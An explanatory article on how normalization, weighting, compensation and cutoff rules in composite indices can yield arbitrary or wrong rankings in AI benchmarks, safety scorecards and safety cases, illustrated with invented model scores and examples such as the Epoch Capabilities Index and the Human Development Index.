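# How the rules for combining scores create errors in AI assessments that no component shows

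## Building one verdict from separately scored parts

An *aggregation error* is a wrong or arbitrary verdict that comes from the rule for combining scores, although every score is correct. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because assessors rarely judge an AI system with a single measurement. They run a set of tests, grade a company on several dozen points, or lay out an argument with many claims, and then reduce the results to a verdict short enough to act on, such as a number, a letter, or a yes or no. The result of each separately scored part is a *component score*. The *aggregation rule* is the full procedure that turns component scores into the verdict. A verdict that is a single number or grade is called a *composite index*.

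These assessments come in three main kinds. A capability test suite measures what a model can do. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for example, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A risk scorecard grades how well a developer handles danger. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, seven reviewers weighed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and each of the nine AI companies surveyed received a single letter grade. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model has no unacceptably dangerous hacking abilities, by breaking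 that claim into ever more specific sub-claims supported by evidence. Safety cases come from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

### The four steps

Test scores, grades and claims are different material, but an assessor has to do the same four things with them: put them on a common scale, choose an operation that combines them, decide how much each one counts, and draw the line at which the result becomes a grade or a decision. In symbols, for k components,

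$$\text{verdict} = \text{cutoff}\big(\text{combine}(w_1 \cdot n(x_1), \dots, w_k \cdot n(x_k))\big)$$

Here x₁ to x_k are the component scores. The function n is the *normalization*, which converts scores in different units or ranges to a common scale. Each w is a *nominal weight*, the weight the published method assigns to that component. "Combine" may mean adding, multiplying, taking the worst value or something else. The *cutoff* turns a continuous result into a tier, a letter or a yes-or-no answer. The formula shows where the choices are made, but real rules don't always follow it exactly. For example, weights are of little use in a rule that takes the worst score, and some assessors apply a cutoff to a component before they combine anything.

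The Intelligence Index has all four. Its largest office-work test produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. To convert the rating for the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. The test has a weight of 15%, so 100 extra Elo points add 0.75 points to the 100-point index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would add 1.5 points. The index combines scores with a weighted average, giving each of four categories 25%. The cutoffs apply within the components. In one of the coding tests, a solution that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, however good the rest of it is.

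In the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, reviewers grade each of six domains with letters that correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, averages the six domains, and converts the result back into a letter. Anthropic's average of 2.66, for example, became a C+. The institute fixes no weights for the indicators inside a domain, so each reviewer decides how much a bug bounty matters compared with an external test.

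A safety case often has no arithmetic, and the steps for combining evidence are harder to spot. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, comes closest to a formula. Its hypothetical developer pays people to attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to bypass them, and enters the estimate into a quantitative model of how much the AI would help someone with bad intentions. In a purely verbal case, somebody still has to decide how to compare one piece of evidence with another, whether one failed claim invalidates the whole argument, and how low a risk is low enough.

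### Component errors and aggregation errors

Component scores can be wrong before anyone combines them. The test itself may be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some of the tests reject correct solutions because they require details the prompt never mentioned, and others accept incomplete solutions. The grader may also be at fault. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers for its index, scores rose slightly, though the ranking stayed largely the same. Sometimes the test fails to run. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that limited answers to five tokens (word fragments), while the service hosting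 GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3%. When the limit was raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.

These are component errors. An auditor can find each of them by looking hard at one component: its tasks, its grader, its logs.

Aggregation errors are different, as an invented example shows. Three models, A, B and C, take three tests, each marked out of 100.

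| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 40 | 66.7 |
| B | 66 | 66 | 65 | 65.7 |
| C | 50 | 94 | 52 | 65.3 |

Suppose the tests measure what they should, the graders made no mistakes, and a second run would give the same nine scores. If we average each model's three scores with equal weights and no rescaling, A wins by one point. Other ordinary rules can put B or C first, such as rescaling each test before averaging, weighting one test more heavily than the others, or not letting A's 90 make up for its 40.

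An auditor who re-runs test 1, reads through the grading of test 2, and looks for leaked answers in test 3 will find nothing wrong, because the components contain no errors. The auditor would have found the same if the assessor had declared B or C the winner, since the check covers only the nine scores, which are identical in all three cases. However careful the check is, its outcome cannot depend on the rule used to combine the scores.

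Whether A's victory is wrong or merely arbitrary depends on what the verdict is for. It is wrong for a buyer whose work relies on the skill in test 3, where A scores lowest of the three by twelve points. If nobody has settled what "best" means, several rules are about equally defensible, and A is first because of the rule the assessor happened to pick.

Whether an error lies in a component or in the rule for combining components depends on the level being examined. In another benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The scoring rule excludes unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions would give 0.2%. Under a standardized set-up the same model scores 70.9%, so neither figure was a good estimate. Someone combining several benchmarks would see the 100% as a bad component,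 while someone examining this benchmark would see that the two readable answers were marked correctly and that the fault lies in the rule that turns answers into a percentage. Berriche and colleagues classify it as a scoring problem.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also represent evaluation as a chain of functions in which aggregation is a separate step. Anyone who has kept the model's answers can therefore change the aggregation rule and recompute the result without running the model again. This means that checking for aggregation errors takes little compute, even though the errors don't show in the components.

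Changing the rule for combining scores can change the order of the leading models without changing which models lead. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how far language models change their register when the prompt calls for it, combines its measurements using four constants that the researchers set by judgement. When they recomputed the ranking with other combining rules, the same four models stayed at the top, but the order of the top three changed. Gemma-3-27B ranks first on one measurement alone, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks first under the published rule, though the uncertainty ranges around the scores overlap heavily.

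In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) averaged the scores of more than 55 models over different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Leaving a task out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

The pattern of the scores probably explains part of this. If one model beats another on every test, no sensible rule can rank it lower, so the choice of rule can reverse their order only when the models are good at different things. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, a review unrelated to AI, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) tried 17 methods on an invented set of ten countries. Most methods gave similar rankings. The differences were mainly in the countries with unbalanced profiles and in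 the methods that derive their weights from the data. Models A and C have similarly unbalanced profiles, which is why the ranking in such a small table can be so unstable. Real leaderboards won't necessarily behave the same way.

### Why assessors take the judgement apart

Assessors could try to avoid these problems by judging the whole system at once. Few do, partly because running tests is expensive and recombining the results costs almost nothing. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reuses the firm's existing tests to build separate indexes for law, medicine, finance and other fields, each with its own weights. The finance and accounting index, for example, puts 30% on carrying out office tasks and 25% on business knowledge.

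Few people know enough to judge biological risk, whistleblowing policy and watermarking alike. The Future of Life Institute assigned its reviewers to domains that fit their backgrounds, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

Breaking a judgement into parts also gives outsiders something to dispute, because a specific claim with evidence attached can be shown to be false in a way that a general impression of safety can't. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer making such a judgement needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Clymer and colleagues complain that existing evaluations of safeguards amount to a "patchwork of evidence" that is often hard to connect to real decisions, and the same is true of components scored without a rule for combining them.

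The last reason to score parts separately is diagnosis. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and want tasks that isolate each one so that developers can see where a model is weak. They also say that these tasks cannot replace end-to-end tests on the work a system will do, and that the end-to-end tests are the ones that should inform deployment decisions. An end-to-end test needs no formula for adding memory to reasoning, since the task already requires both, but it gives much less information about why a model failed.

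Feakins and colleagues go further and object to some of the splitting itself. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", covering only the first stage of a model's training, arguing that the stages of development depend on one another and that the strength of a safety case is that it covers the system as a whole. The objection also applies beyond safety cases. If the danger lies in how two parts interact, and neither part's score reflects the interaction, no rule for combining the scores can recover it.

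### One number or a profile

An assessor needs a single verdict when there is one decision to make, such as whether to release a model or which model to buy. A profile, which lists the component scores side by side with no total, is enough when different readers want different things or when the purpose is to find out what to fix.

A total score can hide large differences between the scores it combines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten cognitive abilities worth 10% each, with 100% representing the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, then a leading model, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. A model that scored 5.7 out of 10 on every ability would also get 57%, though it would be a very different system. Ordinary leaderboards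 contain less extreme cases. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with an Intelligence Index of 26.0, which combines 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. He keeps the four scores next to the total because the total alone hides these differences.

A profile still involves aggregation. Burnell and colleagues prefer profiles, but to draw one they need a single score for each faculty, and they point out that there are many ways to calculate it from the separate tasks. One of their example profiles shows a system that scores above the median person on all ten faculties. That description already combines the scores by requiring every one to exceed the median. A manager who makes a decision from a profile also combines the scores, using an unwritten rule.

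Statisticians were arguing about how to combine scores long before AI developers had to. Their standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability. By 2006, one survey had counted more than 160 such indices. The handbook covers ten steps, from a theory of what the index should measure to the presentation of the results. The fifth step is normalization, the sixth is weighting and aggregation, and the seventh tests how well the result holds up under other choices. Setting cutoffs is not a separate step, since country rankings don't need them, but an AI developer needs cutoffs to decide on a release.

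The handbook describes two camps. Aggregators think that a single overall score can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and policy makers. Non-aggregators prefer to stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The OECD does not try to settle the dispute, but it warns that a composite whose construction is not transparent "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions", and it says that building an index is closer to craftsmanship than to applying accepted scientific rules. The dispute continues. In 2026 a United Nations expert group on measures of progress beyond GDP presented a dashboard of indicators and proposed no composite index, while da Silva Vieira and colleagues used the 2008 handbook as one starting point for asking how to build such an index soundly.

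## Putting scores on a common scale

An assessor who wants one number usually starts with scores that make no sense added together: a percentage of correct answers, an Elo rating, a running time in seconds. Normalization gives each test a zero point and a unit. Most of the common methods use the same formula,

$$n(x) = \frac{x - L}{U - L}$$

where L is the raw score that becomes 0 and U is the raw score that becomes 1. The methods differ in where L and U come from. In a weighted average, one extra raw point on a test with weight w adds w/(U − L) to the composite. An assessor who halves the range therefore doubles the test's influence, while the published weight stays the same. The range acts as a hidden weight.

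### Scales taken from the test itself

The simplest choice is to leave percentages unchanged, with L = 0 and U = 100. The three invented models of the previous section then keep their plain averages, and A stays first. Another advantage is that if a buyer's work is divided equally among the kinds of tasks in the three tests, A's average of 66.7 is the percentage of that work it gets right, regardless of how other models score. But equal percentages can mean very different things on different tests. A score of 40 may be respectable on an open-ended test but is poor on a test where a random guesser gets 25.

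Correction for chance sets L to g, the score expected from random guessing, so that n(x) = (x − g)/(100 − g). On a multiple-choice test with four options, g is 25, and a raw score of 62.5 becomes 50%. The correction also shrinks the range from 100 points to 75, so each point above chance counts a third more. Suppose that, in the example, test 3 offers four options per question and the other two tests are open-ended. The scores on test 3 drop from 40, 65 and 52 to 20, 53.3 and 36. This changes the winner to B, with an average of 61.8, while A and C both average exactly 60.0.

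The method assumes that a test-taker who doesn't know the answer picks at random, but real test-takers can score lower than random guessing would. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a reanalysis of benchmark data from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives skilled human generalists a score of 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correction turns this into −4%, and the assessor has to decide whether to keep the negative score or raise it to zero.

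### Scales taken from the other models

Min-max scaling sets L to the lowest score in the table and U to the highest. It works for any unit and separates the models even if they all score between 60 and 70. On test 1 of the example, the scores run from 50 to 90, so A gets 1, B gets 0.4 and C gets 0. A z-score is the number of standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) by which a score is above or below the average: n(x) = (x − mean)/SD. One extreme result usually distorts the standard deviation less than the range, because the standard deviation depends on every model's score.

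The comparison now includes a weak model D, which scores 60, 0 and 45 on the three tests. The table gives the equal-weight averages of A, B and C under each method.

| Scaling | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | 66.7 | 65.7 | 65.3 | A |
| Chance correction on test 3 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.0 | B |
| Min-max | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 | C |
| Min-max, with D in the table | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.49 | B |
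| Z-scores | −0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | C |
| Z-scores, with D in the table | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.03 | B |

Min-max scaling exactly reverses the order of the raw averages because the tests have different ranges. The ranges are 40, 28 and 25 points, so a raw point on test 3, where A is weakest, counts 1.6 times as much as one on test 1, where A is strongest. D's zero then widens the range of test 2 from 28 points to 94, so a raw point there counts 70% less. C had led because of test 2. Its average stays at 0.49, but A and B both rise above it, although the raw scores of all three are unchanged.

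This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that the order of two models not depend on which other models are in the table. Rankings based on win rates can violate it too. The developer of B could exploit this flaw and gain by submitting D. Min-max scaling can also exaggerate noise. If every model scores between 88 and 92 on a test, it spreads those four points, some of which may be due to luck, over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

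### Ratios to a human or a baseline system

Another way to remove units is to divide each score by a reference score, which amounts to setting L = 0 and U = the reference. A result such as "1.2 times the expert score" is easy to understand, but the lower the reference, the more each raw point counts. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports 43.3% for domain experts and 80.9% for the best model. On GPQA Diamond, the figures are 81.2% and 94.6%. The ratios are 1.87 and 1.17, and a raw point on WMDP Chemistry counts almost twice as much as one on GPQA because the experts scored much lower in chemistry. The choice of reference group matters even more, since replacing the GPQA experts with skilled generalists, who score 22%, would multiply GPQA's contribution by 3.7.

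Computer engineers had a related problem when comparing the speed of machines. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned against taking the ordinary average of normalized results. For example, suppose machine X takes 10 seconds to run one program and 40 seconds to run another, while machine Y takes 20 seconds to run each.

| Machine | Program 1 | Program 2 | Total time | Average ratio, X as baseline | Average ratio, Y as baseline |
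|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 s | 40 s | 50 s | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Y | 20 s | 20 s | 40 s | 1.25 | 1.00 |

With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Switching the baseline to Y makes X's ratios 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower instead. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two programs is the square root of the product of the two ratios. That gives √(2 × 0.5) = 1, a tie, with either machine as the baseline. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the comparison because the baseline's times become a common divisor for every machine's score.

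The tie is consistent, but Y finishes the two programs in a total of 40 seconds and X takes 50. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, held that the time needed for a given amount of work is the ultimate measure of speed, and that by this measure the geometric mean is "consistently wrong". His best example comes from Fleming and Wallace's own paper. Two programs make up 60% and 40% of a workload. The first processor runs them in 20 and 40 units of time, the second in 10 and 80, and the third in 40 and 20. The weighted average times are 28, 38 and 32, so the second processor is the slowest. The weighted geometric means are 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which make it the fastest. Smith recommended adding up the times first and dividing by the baseline's total afterwards if anyone still wants a ratio.

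For running times, Smith's argument seems stronger, at least when the workload is known. But his remedy requires adding seconds to seconds, so it can't be used to combine an Elo rating with a percentage. For such a mixture, the geometric mean makes each test's unit irrelevant, because multiplying every score on one test by the same constant leaves the ratio between two models' composites unchanged. The zero point still matters, however. In the example, the geometric means of the raw scores are 65.7 for B, 63.2 for A and 62.5 for C. Correcting test 3 for chance changes them to 61.5 for B, 55.3 for C and 50.1 for A, so A and C change places. D has a zero on one test, so its geometric mean is zero in either case.

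### Fixed anchors in the Artificial Analysis index

With fixed anchors, the assessor picks L and U in advance and keeps them whatever models arrive later, so a newcomer like D cannot change the scale. Artificial Analysis does this when it converts the Elo rating from AA-Briefcase, the large office-work test in its Intelligence Index. As a formula, the conversion in version 5.0.1 of the index (November 2026) is

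$$n = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

where "clamp" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The test has the same 15% weight as the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, which already has a score between 0 and 100%. A difference of 100 Elo points comes to 0.05, so it counts as much as 5 percentage points on FrontierCode. On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. Nothing about office work or programming makes that worth 5 points of coding rather than 3 or 10. Somebody had to pick an exchange rate.

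The conversion rate can decide which model leads. Suppose model P has an office-work rating of 1,400 and scores 40% on FrontierCode, model Q has 1,200 and 55%, and they are equal on everything else. With the published range of 2,000, P gains 1.5 index points on Q in office work and loses 2.25 in coding, so Q leads by 0.75. With a range of 1,000, P's gain would double to 3 points, and P would lead by 0.75. For models within the shorter range, halving the range has the same effect as raising the office-work weight from 15% to 30% and leaving the other weights unchanged, but the methodology would still list 15%. The shorter range would also lower the ceiling from 2,500 to 1,500, and ratings above the ceiling earn no extra points.

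Artificial Analysis may update these reference values as models improve. That is reasonable, because the index would otherwise become worse at distinguishing between them. But each update will also change how much the test actually affects the index, even if the announced weights stay the same.

Elo ratings bring a second complication because they come from comparisons between models. A model's rating can change after it has completed the test, as new opponents or judgements enter the calculation. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning effort) at 1,000 and, for its index, freezes each model's rating on the day the model is added. The rating on the test's own page can still change, so readers cannot always reproduce the official total from the displayed values, as Raschka (2026) points out.

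Freezing ratings keeps published numbers stable, but it means comparing ratings from different dates. If a model joins at 1,200 and a later calculation puts it at 1,260, a rival that joins on the day of that calculation at 1,240 gets 0.3 more index points for office work, even though the older model is ahead in the current ratings. A recalculation can also change index scores without changing the order of the models, because the index uses the distances between ratings as well. When the firm changed its method of fitting these ratings in version 1.1 of the test, the ratings shifted while the ranking stayed largely the same.

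### Fitted response curves

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, leaves Elo-style tests out of its composite altogether, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. The composite is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Here nobody picks a range for each test. A statistical model estimates how the score on each benchmark rises with a model's general capability, and uses those curves as the conversion. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation for model m on benchmark b:

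$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

C is the model's *latent ability*, which cannot be observed directly and is estimated from the scores. D is the benchmark's *difficulty*, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α is the benchmark's *discrimination*, or how fast scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. The idea comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmark scores because the individual answers are unpublished for many benchmarks.

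The method is attractive because it can compare models that never took the same test. For example, a model that scores 88% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1 has an ability of about 2. If that model scores 50% on a hard benchmark, the hard benchmark has difficulty 2, whatever its slope. A second model, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 73% and so has an ability of 1. A third, tested only on the hard benchmark, also scores 73%, but its ability is 3 if that benchmark's slope is also 1. Real data are noisier, and a computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

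The equation determines abilities only up to a shift and a stretch. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These anchors resemble the 500 and 2,000 in the Artificial Analysis formula, but they stretch the entire scale, so they don't give one benchmark more weight than another.

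The slopes act as weights, in a way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and 13 points are enough. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* links a steep slope to questions of about equal difficulty, which separate models near that level well and other models badly. A benchmark's influence therefore depends on which models are being ranked. An old, easy benchmark helps to rank weak models but contributes almost nothing to the ranking of the latest ones. The choice of benchmarks also acts as a weight. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence.

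### Floors, ceilings and intervals

The curves flatten near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. On ARC-AGI's curve, one percentage point corresponds to 0.2 ECI points around 50% and a full point around 95%. To counter this, Epoch AI uses benchmarks of widely varying difficulty and requires at least four results per model, hoping that some fall on the steep part of a curve.

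The ends of the curve are also slightly wrong. The equation runs from 0% to 100% for every benchmark, but guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-option test, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The standard textbook solution to the first is a guessing parameter, which the Stanford AIMS Lab lists alongside a question's difficulty and discrimination. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this solution, starting each curve at the benchmark's guessing score. It leaves ceilings for later work, so a benchmark can still look extremely difficult when scores have stopped rising because of faulty questions.

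Perfect scores cause another problem, because a score of 100%, taken alone, implies infinite ability. In 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the index, which estimates a distribution of plausible values for each parameter. Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents this as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The new version models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which in general cannot handle a score of exactly 0 or 1, so 100% has to be replaced with a number just below it. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on that number. The objection is plausible, since on ARC-AGI's curve 99% corresponds to an ability 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to an ability 33 points above it. A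 model's other results will dampen the effect, but the choice of number can still move the estimate.

The published intervals are wide even without this. Epoch AI gives the following values in a table whose newest model dates from June 2026:

| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 151.2 to 160.3 |
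| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 144.2 | 140.5 to 159.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |

Almost all the intervals extend further up than down, probably because the curves flatten at the top, so high scores rule out a much weaker model more firmly than a much stronger one. The order of the first two models is very uncertain, but overlapping intervals don't always make an order doubtful. The intervals of GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 overlap, but both estimates depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties, and an error in those difficulties tends to move both estimates in the same direction. This is why the direct comparisons in Barry's version are useful. The frontier has advanced since June, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

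### Is one dimension enough?

The ECI assumes that each model has a single ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but defend it as the simplest assumption to try. Despite this simplification, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explain on average 81% of the variation. The scale also predicts the length of the tasks that models can complete, which was not used in the fit, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data is 0.62.

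The prediction errors follow a pattern across model families. Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. A buyer would notice such differences, because they can change which model ranks higher. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but in software engineering Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Epoch AI responds to this criticism by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity alongside the general one, and by warning that a highly specialized model may get a low general score.

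The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab went further and fitted four abilities, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It did this because most people score almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, and no single scale can produce both orders of difficulty. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single-scale version. Some of that advantage presumably comes from including humans, who fit a single scale worst.

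Estimating more dimensions takes more data, and only 6% of the table had scores in it. Without added assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. To make the runs agree, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. A single ability is a known simplification, but it may still be the safer choice for ranking AI models against one another until someone fills in more of the table.

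The shape of the curve is a less visible assumption. Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere. With the S-shaped curve, going from 95% to 99% on a benchmark represents about ten times as much improvement in ability as going from 50% to 54%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which treats the two improvements as equal. It predicted the scores about as well, so the data don't determine how far apart two models near the top of a benchmark are. The broad trend is more robust. When the researchers refitted the model on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year on the paper's own scale, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

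## Deciding whether a strength may offset a weakness

Once the scores share a scale, the assessor has to combine them, and the rule used determines how far a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. A *compensatory rule*, such as any average, allows this, while a *non-compensatory rule*, such as taking the worst score or requiring a pass on every test, does not. The table applies five common rules to the raw scores of the three invented models: 90, 70 and 40 for A; 66, 66 and 65 for B; and 50, 94 and 52 for C.

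| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ · x₂ · x₃)^(1/3) | 63.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 |
| Minimum | lowest of x₁, x₂, x₃ | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Veto with a floor of 50 | 0 if any x is below 50, otherwise the arithmetic mean | 0 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| All-pass with a mark of 50 | 1 if every x is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

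A wins only under the plain average. Each formula contains a judgement about how much a weakness should lower the combined score, even though the formulas look technical.

With an arithmetic mean, a point is worth the same wherever a model gains it. That is reasonable when the work consists of separate jobs and failing one doesn't spoil the others. With a geometric mean, equal percentage gains are worth the same, so going from 40 to 44 counts as much as going from 90 to 99. A point is worth more where a model is weak, so if A lost a point on test 3, it would need to gain about 2.25 points on test 1 to make up for it.

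With the minimum, no strength can offset a weakness. If A raised its score of 90 to 100, its result would still be 40. The minimum suits cases in which the weakest part decides the outcome, and this is the reasoning behind grading an AI company by its worst safety domain. But the result then depends on a single measurement and carries all of that measurement's noise.

Under a veto, success elsewhere cannot excuse certain failures. For models that avoid those failures, strengths can still offset weaknesses freely. The result can depend heavily on the floor. If it were 40 instead of 50, A would be back in the table and in first place. The all-pass rule is even stricter, because it gives no credit for a near miss or for exceeding the required mark.

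Between the arithmetic mean and the minimum there is a continuous range of rules, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe with the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + \dots + x_k^p}{k}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent p controls how much the rule lets a strength offset a weakness. It is 1 for the arithmetic mean, approaches 0 for the geometric mean and falls towards minus infinity for the minimum. In the example, B overtakes A as p falls to about 0.7, so an assessor who wants strengths to offset weaknesses slightly less than fully would choose B.

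### The Human Development Index

A rule that limits how far a strength can offset a weakness can still imply strange trade-offs. The United Nations Development Programme calculates the Human Development Index from life expectancy, schooling and income per person. In 2010 it replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one would no longer fully offset a low score on another.

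Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). He asked how much extra income would leave a country's index unchanged if its life expectancy fell by a year. The answer follows from the formula. The 2010 index scored life expectancy E from a minimum of 20 years, and the logarithm of income Y from a minimum of $163. Since equal percentage changes in two scores cancel out in a geometric mean, the income that offsets a year of life is approximately

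$$\frac{Y \cdot \ln(Y/163)}{E - 20}$$

The index valued a year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, where income was $176 and life expectancy was 47, and at almost $9,000 in Qatar. That was 0.3% of average income in Zimbabwe and 11% in Qatar, whereas the old arithmetic formula had put it at about a tenth of income in both poor and rich countries. Ravallion concluded that a poor country's index could rise with a little economic growth even if its health care collapsed. He argued that a different formula could have largely avoided this while still limiting how far a strength can offset a weakness.

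The geometric mean is designed to give the most weight to the weakest component. In Zimbabwe, the weakest component was income, which scored about 0.01 out of 1, so tiny gains in income could make up for large losses in health. The same can happen in an AI index. The weak model D scored zero on test 2, and a single point there would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 13.9.

In *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011), Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi defended the new index by arguing that it measures people's capabilities and is not a welfare function, so nobody should read its exchange rates as the price of a life. That is a fair point about interpretation, but the exchange rates still determine which countries rise and fall in the ranking. They also depend on normalization. When UNDP later lowered the minimum income to $100, the exchange rate for a country with Zimbabwe's 2010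 figures rose from 50 cents to about $3.70.

### How far rankings move

In their July 2026 review, da Silva Vieira and colleagues used five indicators for the ten invented countries: carbon emissions, material footprint, life expectancy, education and income. They compared the rankings from 16 alternative methods with the ranking from the arithmetic mean, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the alternatives had correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the rank of each method's winner under the arithmetic mean.

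| Method | Correlation with the arithmetic mean | Countries that changed rank | Winner's rank on the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | 5 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean with unequal weights | 0.92 | 5 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0.88 | 10 | 3 |
| PROMETHEE (graded pairwise preferences, unequal weights) | 0.75 | 10 | 2 |
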